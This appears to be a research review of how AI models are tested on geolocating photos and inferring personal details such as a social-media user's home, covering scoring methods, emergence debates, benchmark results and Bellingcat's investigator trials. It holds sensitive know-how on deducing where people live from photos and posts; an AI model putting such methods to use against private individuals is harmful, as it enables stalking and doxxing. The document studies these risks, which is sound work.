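# Measuring what AI models can deduce beyond what their developers expect

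## What counts as deduction, and how it is scored

Inference ability is a model's capacity to work out a fact that its input does not state, using clues in that input and general knowledge. Researchers mostly study it as separate tasks. Geolocation means working out where an image was taken from what it shows, with no location data in the file. Attribute inference means deducing a personal trait, such as age, income or home town, that the person has not mentioned. Author identification means naming the writer of an unsigned text. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) that vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can geolocate photos without being trained to do so. An ability that nobody trained for is easy to miss, and whether it counts as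 a surprise depends largely on how testers measure it.

In Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs*, Radu Casapu, a student and expert player of GeoGuessr (an online game in which players place Street View scenes on a map), deduced the region shown in a photograph of a country road. A white-walled house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which narrowed the location to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia. A model that knows the same things about roofs, trees and signposts may reach the same conclusion, but these three clues are not enough to identify the village.

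The next example is an unsigned paragraph invented for illustration: "Forty essays to mark before half-term, and the tram sat outside the ground for twenty minutes because of the match. Tea was stone cold when I got in. Mum still says I should have stayed in nursing." The marking and the half-term suggest a teacher in Britain. "Tea" for an evening meal suggests the north of England or the Midlands, and a tram line past a football ground narrows the location to a few cities, including Manchester and Sheffield. The change of career makes it unlikely that the writer is as young as twenty-one. These three sentences alone are not enough to identify the writer by name, though a model exposed to the writer's signed work might recognise the phrasing.

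### Four routes to a right answer

The nursing career needs no deduction, because the text states it. The same would be true of the village's name if it appeared on a road sign. A model can also answer correctly from memory, if its training data included the same photograph with a caption or the same post with a byline, or it can find the answer with a search engine or a reverse image search. A score alone does not show whether the model inferred the answer from clues, so testers have to block or measure reading, recall and lookup.

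Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of each user's posts. The posts came from GeoText, a collection of geotagged tweets that has been public since 2010, so the models might have recalled the locations rather than deduced them. To check for this, Anthropic gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users. No model could place them, and the median errors of 800 to 2,000 km were worse than the 677 km from always guessing New York City. The models had a search tool, but a monitor rejected any query that contained a pseudonym or a word-for-word run from a post.

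At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users within 1 km. Of these, 95 (70%) had mentioned a dormitory, a named venue, a street or a postcode. Another 17 (13%) had not, and a model located them from dialect, local television, transit lines and sports teams. Anthropic attributed the remaining 23 (17%) mostly to luck, because the model identified the right metropolitan area and guessed the city centre, and the user happened to live nearby. So 17 people, or 1% of the whole set, are clear cases of inference at this precision. This count is strict, because some of the other 95 cases are at least partly inference. A postcode is close to a stated fact, but a model given a dormitory's name must still know or find out where the dormitory is.

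For photographs the controls are simpler. Testers strip the location data from the file, switch off search, and use images the model is unlikely to have seen in training. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 23 models in a copy of Street View with no internet connection. They used 42 locations from championship rounds, which models might have seen discussed, and 80 unpublished locations they picked themselves, leaving out starting views with famous landmarks. The models ranked almost identically on both sets, and 19 of the 23 did better on the unpublished one, whereas memorising the championship rounds would have had the opposite effect.

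### Able, and willing to say so

A model's score on the same benchmark can fall far below its ability. The instructions allow "I do not know" as an answer, but an episode without a location earns zero points out of 5,000. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points over all 80 locations. When it named a location, it averaged 4,324, slightly more than the 4,221 of GPT-5.4, which answered all 80. Mao and colleagues treat the 4,324 average only as a diagnostic, since a model may answer just the easy ones. It is still strong evidence that the 1,243 average reflects GPT-5.2's readiness to guess as much as its ability to identify locations.

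Testers differ on whether to count a non-answer as a miss. Anthropic's *GeoText User Geolocation* counts a user the model declined to place as a miss at every distance, according to a chart note. In the comparison by Grainge and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 gave no usable answer to 33% of images on average, yet its average accuracy at naming the country was 77.5%, which is possible only if the country score left out the unanswered images. An outright refusal also hides any ability the model has, so a refusal rate alone doesn't show what the model could have deduced.

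### Where the right answers come from

To score a guess, a tester needs the correct answer from a source the model cannot see. Photos often include the location in their geotags. Anthropic used Flickr photos with precise geotags and hid the tags from the model. Street View images come with the camera's coordinates. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* takes known locations from five maps made by GeoGuessr players, one of which consists of user-uploaded photos. Bellingcat left five photos out of its retest, reported in GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, because an earlier article had already published them.

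Correct answers about people are harder to establish. Anthropic defined a GeoText user's home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which the user sent the largest share of messages. For some users that could be an office, so a guess "within 1 km of home" is within 1 km of an estimate. For unsigned texts, testers usually take writing by a known author and remove the name. Testers can also invent the people, as Anthropic did for a task on linking accounts across platforms. The correct answers are then known exactly, but Anthropic concedes that the generated posts have repetitive, artificial phrasing.

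### The scores

Distance error is the length of the shortest path over the Earth's surface between the guess and the true place. With latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, differences Δφ in latitude and Δλ in longitude, and an Earth radius r of 6,371 km, it is

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) ).

Over a whole test set, the median error describes the typical guess. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) notes that a few guesses on the wrong continent dominate the mean.

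Many tests instead report the share of guesses within a fixed radius. By convention, 1 km stands for the right street, 25 km for the right city and 750 km for the right country. Some papers call this share "Recall@1km", although it is mostly unrelated to recall as defined below.

GeoGuessr points turn distance into a number from 0 to 5,000. The company does not publish its rule. The formula that players and researchers have worked out is

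points = 5,000 · exp(−10d/D),

where D is the diagonal of the map, about 14,917 km for the whole world. A miss of 1,000 km earns about 2,560 points, 100 km about 4,680, 25 km about 4,920 and 1 km about 4,997. Points thus separate the right continent from the wrong one very well and the right street from the right city hardly at all. GeoBench gives the full 5,000 for any miss smaller than 25 metres or 0.001% of the map's greatest extent, whichever is larger.

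Tasks with a list of candidates, such as possible authors or income brackets, use top-1 and top-3 accuracy. Top-1 is the share of cases in which the model's first choice is correct, and top-3 is the share in which the correct answer is among its first three choices. Top-3 is more informative for anyone who can check three names by hand.

Precision and recall matter when a model is allowed not to answer. Suppose it faces 100 anonymous accounts, names an owner for 40 and gets 30 right. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 75%. Its recall, the share of all targets it correctly identifies, is 30%. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 43%. Abstention, or declining to guess when the evidence is too weak, usually raises precision and lowers recall. Anyone who would act on a wrong name has good reason to want a model to abstain, but GeoGuessr points never reward abstention, since even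 a guess on the wrong continent scores above zero.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The Brier score measures confidence and correctness together, and lower scores are better. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the squared difference between the probability the model gave and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

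### Sudden abilities and the scores that make them

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3's score on three-digit arithmetic stayed near zero through several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

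Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer of L tokens earns credit only when all of them are right, its accuracy is roughly p to the power L. If p rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on a five-token answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the jump in arithmetic became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

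Wei and colleagues had themselves found that the probability of the right answer was already improving on six BIG-Bench tasks while accuracy stayed flat. They added that this did not let anyone predict where accuracy would start to rise sharply.

Later experiments only partly support the reply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and found that accuracy on exam-style questions stayed at chance until the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when they scored the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random starting points. At some sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned the skill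 and a group that had not, even under continuous scores. The chance that a run would learn the skill changed gradually with size. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that the probability of the correct token jumped within single training runs, on average earlier in larger models.

Attempts to predict jumps in performance have also had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18. However, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports forecasting several supposedly emergent jumps from models that scored barely above chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) offers a fair reading of the evidence, which is that the choice of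 score or the mixture of tasks partly explains many jumps, and some are real transitions. These experiments show how scores can behave, but they used arithmetic, exam questions and artificial puzzles, so they don't establish what happened in geolocation or author identification.

A worked example shows that the same point applies to photographs. Suppose there are four successive models, each with a tenth of the previous one's median error, and that the errors are log-normal, meaning that their natural logarithms follow a bell curve, whose standard deviation here is 2. The share of guesses within r km of the truth is then Φ((ln r − ln m)/2), where m is the median error in km and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

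| Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 0.03% | 3% | 44% |
| 100 km | 1% | 24% | 84% |
| 10 km | 12.5% | 68% | 98% |
| 1 km | 50% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Progress is steady in the left-hand column. A tester who watches only the street-level share sees little or no progress at first, then an ability that seems to appear suddenly. With 100 test photos, the 1,000 km model would almost certainly score zero, because it would take about 3,600 photos to expect a single street-level hit. A tester who watches the country-level share sees most of the gain early and little afterwards.

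Real errors spread more widely. Anthropic reports a median error of 37 km for Claude Mythos Preview on 6,000 photos, with 23.7% within 1 km. If the errors were log-normal, those two figures would imply a spread of about 5, and the street-level shares for the same four medians would be 8%, 18%, 32% and 50%, a much more gradual rise. The spread also differs between models. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have nearly the same median error, 384 and 385 km, but Sonnet 5 places 9.9% of photos within 1 km and Kimi K3 places 16.7%.

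### Measuring "beyond expectation"

Surprise becomes measurable if someone writes down a forecast before the test. The excess is then the observed score minus the forecast, with both referring to the same score, the same test items and the same elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. A positive excess larger than the sampling error means that the model did better than expected. (At 12.5% on 100 photos, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.)

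The excess depends on the forecast as well as the model. Suppose someone has seen the results for the first two models in the table and must predict the street-level share for the third. If they extend the rise from 0.03% to 1% in a straight line, they predict about 2%. The actual result is 12.5%, so the excess is more than 10 points. If they instead assume that the median error shrinks by another factor of ten, with the same spread, they predict 12.5% and the excess is zero. Because the same model tested on the same photographs can produce such different excesses, a forecast should come with the reasoning behind it.

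We can calculate how far a model exceeds its developer's expectations only if those expectations are stated as numbers. In an account by Georgia Tech (2026), the researcher Ritter recalls that OpenAI played down privacy worries about GPT-4 Vision on the ground that it was not good at geolocation beyond recognising a city or a famous monument. By this account, Ritter's team found that OpenAI was wrong, but nobody can calculate by how much, because "not good" doesn't specify how close the model's guesses would be or for what share of photos.

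## Working out where a photo was taken

A vision-language model usually works out a photograph's coordinates in stages. It picks out details, connects them with places it has learned about, and narrows the area until one place fits best. Some models can also zoom in, search the web or consult a map.

### From details to coordinates

Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro works out where a photo from Jakarta was taken. The model reads the words "KHUSUS INAP" and "KELUAR", which narrow the location to Indonesia or Malaysia. It also identifies the place name "GAMBIR", the logo of the railway company KAI and, in the distance, the National Monument. These clues place the camera near Gambir station, and the tropical plants and road surface are consistent with that location. According to Zhang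 and Cheng, the model then compares the scene with Google Maps and Street View before giving a latitude and longitude.

Reading a sign is only useful if the model knows what the words refer to. *GeoReasoner* (2024) gives the example of a taxi with the word "COMFORT" on it. GPT-4V connected the word to ComfortDelGro, a taxi company in Singapore, while the weaker model LLaVA did not recognise it. A sign can also mislead a model. LLaVA got the location wrong because of a large "NEW YORK" sign on a street in Lhasa, Tibet, but GPT-4V still named Lhasa.

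A model may be unable to read small lettering when it processes a whole picture at reduced resolution. Cropping to a sign and enlarging it gives the model more pixels, and some models, such as the Chinese GLM-4.5V, can do this themselves.

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turns the stages into a fixed procedure called GeoTrace. Before guessing, the model must list what it sees and give each item a confidence score. The list covers about 20 kinds of clue, including script, shop signs, kerbs, bins, trees and the position of the sun. The model then chooses a country, a state or province, a city, a neighbourhood and a street, in that order, and searches the web to check its choices. It must stop at the last level the evidence supports. In one photo, the model identified signs for Sephora, Blue Nile and Pinstripes below several floors of flats. It chose an open-air shopping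 district in Austin, Texas, where all three have branches.

The procedure makes a large difference to the measured accuracy. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini where each photo was taken, it placed 7.6% of them within 1 km. Web search raised the share to 11.0%, and GeoTrace raised it to 17.0% for less than 20 cents a photo. A tester who only asked the plain question would have measured less than half the street-level accuracy that the model reached with GeoTrace.

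Different clues help at different levels of precision. When Gemini 3 Flash placed a photo within 1 km, its reasoning mentioned signs in 69% of cases and small street fixtures, such as hydrants and bollards, in 66%. When it placed a photo only roughly, its reasoning mostly mentioned the type of landscape (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%). These counts come from what the model wrote, which may differ from what it used. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) found that many models explain their evidence badly even when they get the location right.

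Editing the photos is a better test, and Shi and colleagues also did this in their work on protecting privacy. When they removed the telling details, GPT-5-mini's share of guesses within 1 km fell from 17.0% to 10.9%, but its share within 750 km fell only from 78.7% to 75.4%. So the model needs the small details to find the street but can mostly find the country without them. False clues reduced accuracy far more than missing ones. In a photo of a ship in San Diego, for example, an image editor replaced the American flag with an Australian one and the word "BERKELEY" with "SYDNEY". Edits like these cut the share within 1 km to 2.5% and the share within 750 km to 35.6%.

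Zhang and Cheng suggest that models do either very well or very badly depending on whether they find "decisive evidence". On their 300 street panoramas, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error of 1.1 km but a mean error of 141 km. They also point out that clues don't vary smoothly over a map. Spanish colonial architecture might suggest Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but never a random spot 200 km from Mexico City.

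That argument about clues is plausible, but the gap between median and mean is weak evidence for it. A single log-normal distribution with a spread of about 3.1 matches both the observed median and the observed mean, without separate groups of good and bad guesses. It would put 84% of guesses within 25 km, close to the actual 82%.

### From matching photos to asking a general model

Researchers worked on this problem long before chatbots could accept images. In 2008 James Hays and Alexei Efros published IM2GPS, a method that estimates where a photo was taken by finding similar pictures in a large collection of geotagged photos. It works well for landmarks, but badly where the collection has few photos or where distant places look alike.

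PlaNet, published in 2016, divided the world into cells and trained a neural network to choose the one where a photo was taken. Smaller cells allow more precise answers but leave many cells with few training photos. PIGEON (2024), also trained specifically for geolocation, reached a median error of 44 km on Street View scenes, compared with 151 km for GeoGuessr players in the Champion Division, the top 0.01%. PIGEON's developers withheld the trained model because of the ethical risks.

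Hays, now at Georgia Tech, reviews this history in the slides for a 2026 lecture and then asks, "Why don't we just ask ChatGPT?" General models turned out to be competitive with many systems built for the task.

Models can probably work out where a photo was taken because ordinary training material contains a lot of geographic information. Photos on the web come with captions, addresses and travel stories, so a model that learns to connect pictures with text also learns what streets in Lisbon or Jakarta look like. Text without pictures adds facts such as which company runs taxis in Singapore.

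IDEFICS, a model with published training data, supports this explanation. It was trained on sources such as Wikipedia and large collections of web pages and captioned images. In the tests by Grainge and colleagues, it named the right country for 70% of images, though this figure, like o3's, apparently leaves out unanswered images. IDEFICS left three-quarters of the images unanswered. Even on its best test set, it placed only 5% of images within 1 km of the correct location.

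Larger models seem to know more about particular streets. Grainge and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-4.1 on photos resembling social media posts. From smallest to largest, the models placed 30%, 52% and 61% of the photos within 1 km of the true location. Size matters less for identifying countries. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* that the small Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B named the correct country for 80% of their Street View images, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro for 81%. On Grainge and colleagues' Flickr photos, the same two models placed 6.6% and 14.8% within 1 km.

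Anthropic similarly attributes its Mythos models' lead over Opus 5 to better vision and world knowledge. One of its test photos shows a pub called the Stag's Head, which Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both associated the name with a more famous pub in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 chose Wellington, while Opus 5 went back and forth between locations before choosing Melbourne.

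### Street views and social media photos

In a test published in February 2025, Jay and colleagues sampled cities of at least 50,000 people from every continent and size class, and took a Street View image from a random point within 10 km of each, facing a random direction. This gave 1,602 images from 88 countries. A model is very unlikely to have seen the same view in training. The prompt told each model to act as a competitive GeoGuessr player, describe the useful details and then guess the location.

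OpenAI's o1 did best, with a median error of 183 km. It named the correct country for 85% of images but the correct city for only 14%. GPT-4o's median error was 216 km and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 382 km, while the weakest open model was off by more than 3,500 km. Eight volunteers, including the authors, had a median error above 3,600 km, but they had little or no experience with GeoGuessr. The correlation between people's errors and GPT-4o's was only 0.2, so they tended to fail on different images.

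On a subset of 319 images, models could turn the camera after each guess and guess again. GPT-4o's median error fell from 226 km to 151 km by the third guess and 127 km by the fourth, then rose to 140 km on the fifth. Its third-guess median matched the Champion Division's 151 km, though the players had seen different scenes. The smaller GPT-4o mini hardly improved, going from 444 km to 434 km.

In August 2025, Grainge and colleagues compared 25 models on four datasets. IM2GPS has 237 Flickr photos, and IM2GPS3k has 3,000. Another 500 street views came from OSV5, whose collection covers 225 countries and territories, including many rural areas. GPTGeoChat has 1,000 images chosen to resemble what people post on social media.

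GPT-4.1 led on all four datasets, but its accuracy varied widely. It placed 61% of the GPTGeoChat images within 1 km, compared with 23% on IM2GPS and 19% on IM2GPS3k. On OSV5, it placed 11.6% within 100 km.

Grainge and colleagues conclude that models are better at locating photos of places where people gather than photos of places in general. Writing is probably a large part of the reason, because about 85% of the GPTGeoChat images contain text. The name on a shop sign can be enough for a model to recall the address. Every model's score on that set is a whole percentage, which would be unlikely with 1,000 images and suggests that each model was tested on about 100. If so, the standard error is about 5 points, and GPT-4.1's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 60%, could be due to chance.

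The low score on OSV5 probably means that the general models of 2025 missed usable clues in generic street views. *Pinpoint* (2026) reports that a baseline system trained on this kind of image finds the right region for 39% of the collection's test images and the right country for 68%. The comparison with the general models is rough because a region is often larger than a circle of 100 km.

GeoBench, whose results Epoch AI takes from an outside leaderboard, can show such differences directly. Besides the map of user-uploaded photos, it has one for cities, one for the countryside and two mixed ones. Models get an image and a basic prompt encouraging them to look for clues, and must return coordinates and a country. On one of the mixed maps, most models saw 100 images, but some expensive ones saw as few as 20. With 20 images, one lucky guess raises the country score by 5 points.

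### When search, reasoning and captions help

In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether more tools and more reasoning always improve a model's guess. They ran 13 models on EarthWhere, a benchmark of 810 images.

Models had to pick which of four countries each of 500 panoramas came from, and the wrong options were mostly neighbouring countries. Qian and colleagues had filtered out easy images, such as those with national flags or distinctive writing on shops. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Web search lowered the scores slightly on average, and lowered GPT-4o's by 13.2%, because a picture without names or unusual buildings offers very little to search for. High reasoning effort was no better than medium for most models, and GPT-5 did a little worse with it.

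The other 310 images come from videos in which people show how they work out a location, 188 from the Chinese site Bilibili and 122 from YouTube. These images contain more detail, and web search raised the average score for answers in words on them by a relative 6.5%. GPT-5 benefited more on the YouTube images for which it had to give coordinates, where web search raised the share of its answers within 1 km of the true location from 51% to 64%.

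Medium reasoning effort also beat low effort on these images, but high effort added nothing on average. On YouTube images with answers in words, going from medium to high effort raised o3's score from 80% to 90% and lowered GPT-5's from 83% to 76%. I would not read much into either change because, judging by the published percentages, only about 26 images were involved, so each is worth almost 4 percentage points.

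Extra searching or reasoning can make a model's answer worse. GPT-4o located one photo correctly without web search, but with search on it overlooked the trees and fencing and chose the wrong place. GLM-4.5V worked out the correct territory from a coastline, then rejected it after further reasoning. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right details in another case but stopped searching too early to find the spot.

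Reverse image search did even worse in the tests by Jay and colleagues. After GPT-4o saw the top ten Google Lens results, its median error rose from 197 km to 368 km, which they attribute to irrelevant results. They also report that the share of answers with the correct country fell from 80% to 4%. This is hard to reconcile with the median, since half of the guesses were still within 368 km of the right place. An error in how the second answers recorded the country seems more likely than a real drop that large.

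The text supplied with a photo can matter more than the choice of model. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) collected 1,080 street views across South Korea, spread evenly over nine types of place and four groups of cities and counties. They showed each image to ten models, first alone, then with an everyday caption, and then with a caption that revealed the location or somewhere nearby.

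With the image alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, placing 15.9% of photos within 1 km of their true location. The revealing captions raised this to 56.5%. They also raised GPT-4.1 nano from 3.1% to 21.9%, so the weakest GPT model with such a caption beat the strongest model without one. Everyday captions had little effect. With them, o3 rose from 9.9% to 13.9%, but GPT-4o fell from 7.6% to 5.8%. The large gains therefore come mostly from reading a stated location and are weak evidence of inference. They still matter for privacy because people post photos with revealing captions.

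### Taking the landmarks out

Three of these tests included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results varied widely between them. The EarthWhere figures are for images where the task was to give coordinates, with web search off.

| Test images | Tested by | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Frames from YouTube videos, mostly Europe and America | Qian and colleagues | 58.1% |
| Panoramas near the world's largest cities | Zhang and Cheng | 49.0% |
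| South Korean street views, no caption | Wang and colleagues | 15.9% |
| Frames from Bilibili videos, mostly China | Qian and colleagues | 2.1% |

A score means little without a description of the test photos, and the share that show landmarks is one of the main things to check. Suppose a model can place 90% of landmark photos within 1 km but only 10% of ordinary ones. It would score 50% on a test set that is half landmarks and 10% on a set with none. Someone who wants to know whether a stranger could find the street in an ordinary holiday photo needs the 10% figure. Landmarks also make it more likely that the model is recalling a place rather than deducing it, because they appear in many captioned photos.

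In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that, across ten models, identifiable landmarks, urban settings, outdoor scenes and street-level views all predicted success in locating a photo. However, the models themselves had labelled the photos for these features. A model that recognises a building is more likely to report a landmark, so the result may exaggerate how much landmarks matter.

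Shi and colleagues removed photos of landmarks before testing. They started with public collections, including IM2GPS3k, and added 46 photos taken by members of their own group. They then used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, to discard any image that scored above 0.75 against phrases such as "a photo of a landmark". People checked the remaining images and removed those showing famous landmarks, clearly identifiable places of interest or anything else that directly gave away the location.

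This left 525 outdoor photos: 150 of residential areas, 145 natural scenes, 135 urban scenes and 95 centred on people. With GeoTrace and web search, the results for all four types together were:

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% | 78.9% | 9 km |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 48.4% | 66.9% | 29 km |

The clue counts suggest that some of the four types of photo are easier to locate precisely than others. Signs and street fixtures accompany most of the precise hits, and they are much more likely to appear in a residential or urban photo than in a photo of a forest. Natural scenes should mostly allow only a rough guess at the region. This is bad for someone worried about stalking, since a photo of a residential street may show where a person lives.

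The filter let through ordinary shop signs, as the photo from Austin shows. Some pictures also contained distinctive combinations of details that worked like landmarks, and these accounted for 35% of the cases in which a model still found the precise location after the protective edits. At least 479 of the photos came from existing datasets, so some may have been in the models' training data. Even so, locating a quarter of ordinary outdoor photos to within 1 km is a high rate for an inexpensive model.

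### Newer models and the remaining hard cases

Anthropic tested models on Flickr photos without allowing them tools. The median error was 37 km for Mythos Preview, 47 km for Mythos 5 and 181 km for Opus 5. Mythos 5 placed 23.1% of photos within 1 km of the true location, and Opus 5 placed 18.0%. Photos from after the models' training cutoff gave a similar spread of results, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

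Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photos, because both Mythos models beat the Champion Division's 151 km. However, the players and the models were tested differently, in ways that could favor either side. The players could look and move around a Street View scene, which should have helped them, while the models had a single still photo. But Anthropic removed photos that were impossible to place, and it doesn't mention removing photos of landmarks, which are common in Flickr collections.

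*GeoAgent* (2026) reports an even lower median error of 5 km for Gemini 3 Flash, which could explore its surroundings in street-level imagery. The model named the right city half the time. GPT-5 Mini named the right country more often (81% of the time) and had a lower mean error, so Gemini 3 Flash must have made some very large mistakes. Letting models explore without limit cost much more and did not meaningfully improve results.

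Most models still have difficulty narrowing a location from country to city. In the same test, country accuracy ranged from 52% to 81% and city accuracy from 14% to 50%. Plants, climate and the side of the road people drive on are enough to identify a country, but identifying a city usually requires knowledge of local businesses, street fixtures or building styles.

That knowledge is uneven. Li and colleagues found that models did better in North America and Western Europe than in less documented regions. In South Korea, the models tended to place photos from other cities in Seoul, and no model located more than 3.5% of the uncaptioned images within 100 metres. HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, had no advantage and placed under 4% within 1 km. The gap between YouTube and Bilibili images also suggests uneven knowledge, although the Bilibili videos may have featured harder puzzles.

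Li and colleagues report that indoor photos are also harder to locate, and the larger tests include few or none. Street View is almost entirely outdoors, and Shi and colleagues deliberately excluded indoor scenes. A low error on street photos is therefore poor evidence of how well a model can locate a photo taken in someone's kitchen, where the useful clue might be a plug socket, a food label or the view through the window.

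## How professional investigators test the same skill

Open-source investigators establish facts from publicly available material, and they often have to show exactly where someone took a photo or video. Bellingcat, an investigative group, geolocates images for its own reporting and publishes guides to the method. In its 2023 article *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, Dennis Kovtun explains that investigators often know the town or region at the start and try to narrow it down to a precise spot.

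Once investigators have a candidate spot, they compare the photo with satellite and street-level images of it. Features such as a bend in the road, the gap between two towers and the line of the hills should all match. Investigators then report the coordinates and the matching features so that readers can repeat the comparison, because even a correct guess is only a lead without this evidence.

Finding a location is only one part of an investigator's job. Bellingcat runs a training site with 114 challenges, in categories that include working out when a picture was taken, identifying munitions and analysing audio. The official solutions set out the steps behind each answer.

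### Bellingcat's trials from 2023 to 2025

Kovtun tested Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, two early chatbots that accepted images. He removed the metadata from each photo, told the chatbots the city and the date, and asked for precise coordinates.

The first photo showed Edmonton's City Hall, which has a pyramid-shaped glass roof. Bing chose a bridge about 1.5 km away, although the picture shows no bridge, and named the right building only after Kovtun described the roof. Bard needed the same hint. Neither chatbot could identify the second scene, a shopping centre with company logos on its front. When Kovtun showed them the logos separately, Bing mistook the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's logo for Stack Overflow's or Netflix's, and Bard mistook it for Adobe's.

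Bing's coordinates for a street corner in Ottawa were only about 210 metres off. Most benchmarks would count this as correct, since it is well within 1 km and would earn 4,999 of 5,000 GeoGuessr points. But Bing already had the name of the city, and it cited a Flickr album that doesn't exist and a "Parliament Hill" sign that isn't in the picture. It also reported camera settings, although the file contained none. After much prompting, Bard named the right market district for the same corner. Kovtun could tell that this answer was roughly right only because he knew the area.

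By April 2025 the models had "improved dramatically" since 2023, according to Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins (quoted in Willison, 2025). He compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, which speeds up the work but still leaves the cook to check the result.

In June 2025 Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its staff's holiday photos, for a total of 500 tests. The photos came from every continent and ranged from cities to remote countryside, with and without signs or distinctive buildings. According to a forum post, *Saturday OSINT Special*, the prompt was neutral and gave no extra context. Bellingcat scored each answer from 0, for no attempt to name a location, to 10, for an accurate and specific place such as a neighbourhood, trail or landmark.

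The baseline was Google Lens, a reverse image search that investigators already used. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, and Lens beat most of the other models. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did better than Lens, "but not by much".

Bellingcat repeated the trial in August with 24 models and the 20 photos it had not yet published. Google AI Mode, a search product built on a version of Gemini 2.5, came first, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. This suggests that how a product uses search can matter as much as the model inside it.

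GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its slower Thinking mode. o4-mini-high had correctly identified a city street in a photo with skyscrapers in the background, but GPT-5 Thinking got the country wrong. Bellingcat also gave five of the hardest photos to GPT-5 Pro, which cost €200 a month, and it was no more accurate than o4-mini-high. By then, OpenAI had removed o4-mini-high from ChatGPT's menu.

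One of the photos shows a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel just beyond the dunes. In June, most of the older models named the right country but the wrong town. Many chose Scheveningen, whose Ferris wheel is on a pier. In August, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed the beach in France. Google AI Mode was the only model in either round to name Noordwijk.

A guess of Scheveningen, roughly 20 km down the coast from Noordwijk, would earn more than 4,900 GeoGuessr points and count as the right city under the usual 25 km rule. An investigator would reject it because the photo shows dunes where Scheveningen has a pier.

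The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) republished Bellingcat's August report, which warns that most of the models invented something at some point and that even the best sometimes confidently gave a wrong location.

### Newer trials by journalists

Bellingcat ran its next round in response to Anthropic's claim that its models were approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photos. For *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave each model 52 photos that had never appeared on the internet. The photos were harder than before, and each model had to answer with a single pair of coordinates. The systems tested included Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi models, along with the commercial service GeoSeer and GeoClip, an older system built only for geolocation.

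They scored the answers in GeoGuessr points, which barely distinguish close guesses. Cutting an error from 500 km to 50 km gains about 1,260 points, while cutting it from 5 km to 500 metres gains 15. They therefore added a logarithmic score from 0 to 100, in which every tenfold reduction in error counts the same.

Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the 52 photos within 25 km, and several placed at least 10 within 1 km. Postma and Ramalho call this a marked improvement, but they stress that no model came close to finding the exact spot every time and that in a military setting such an error can get people killed.

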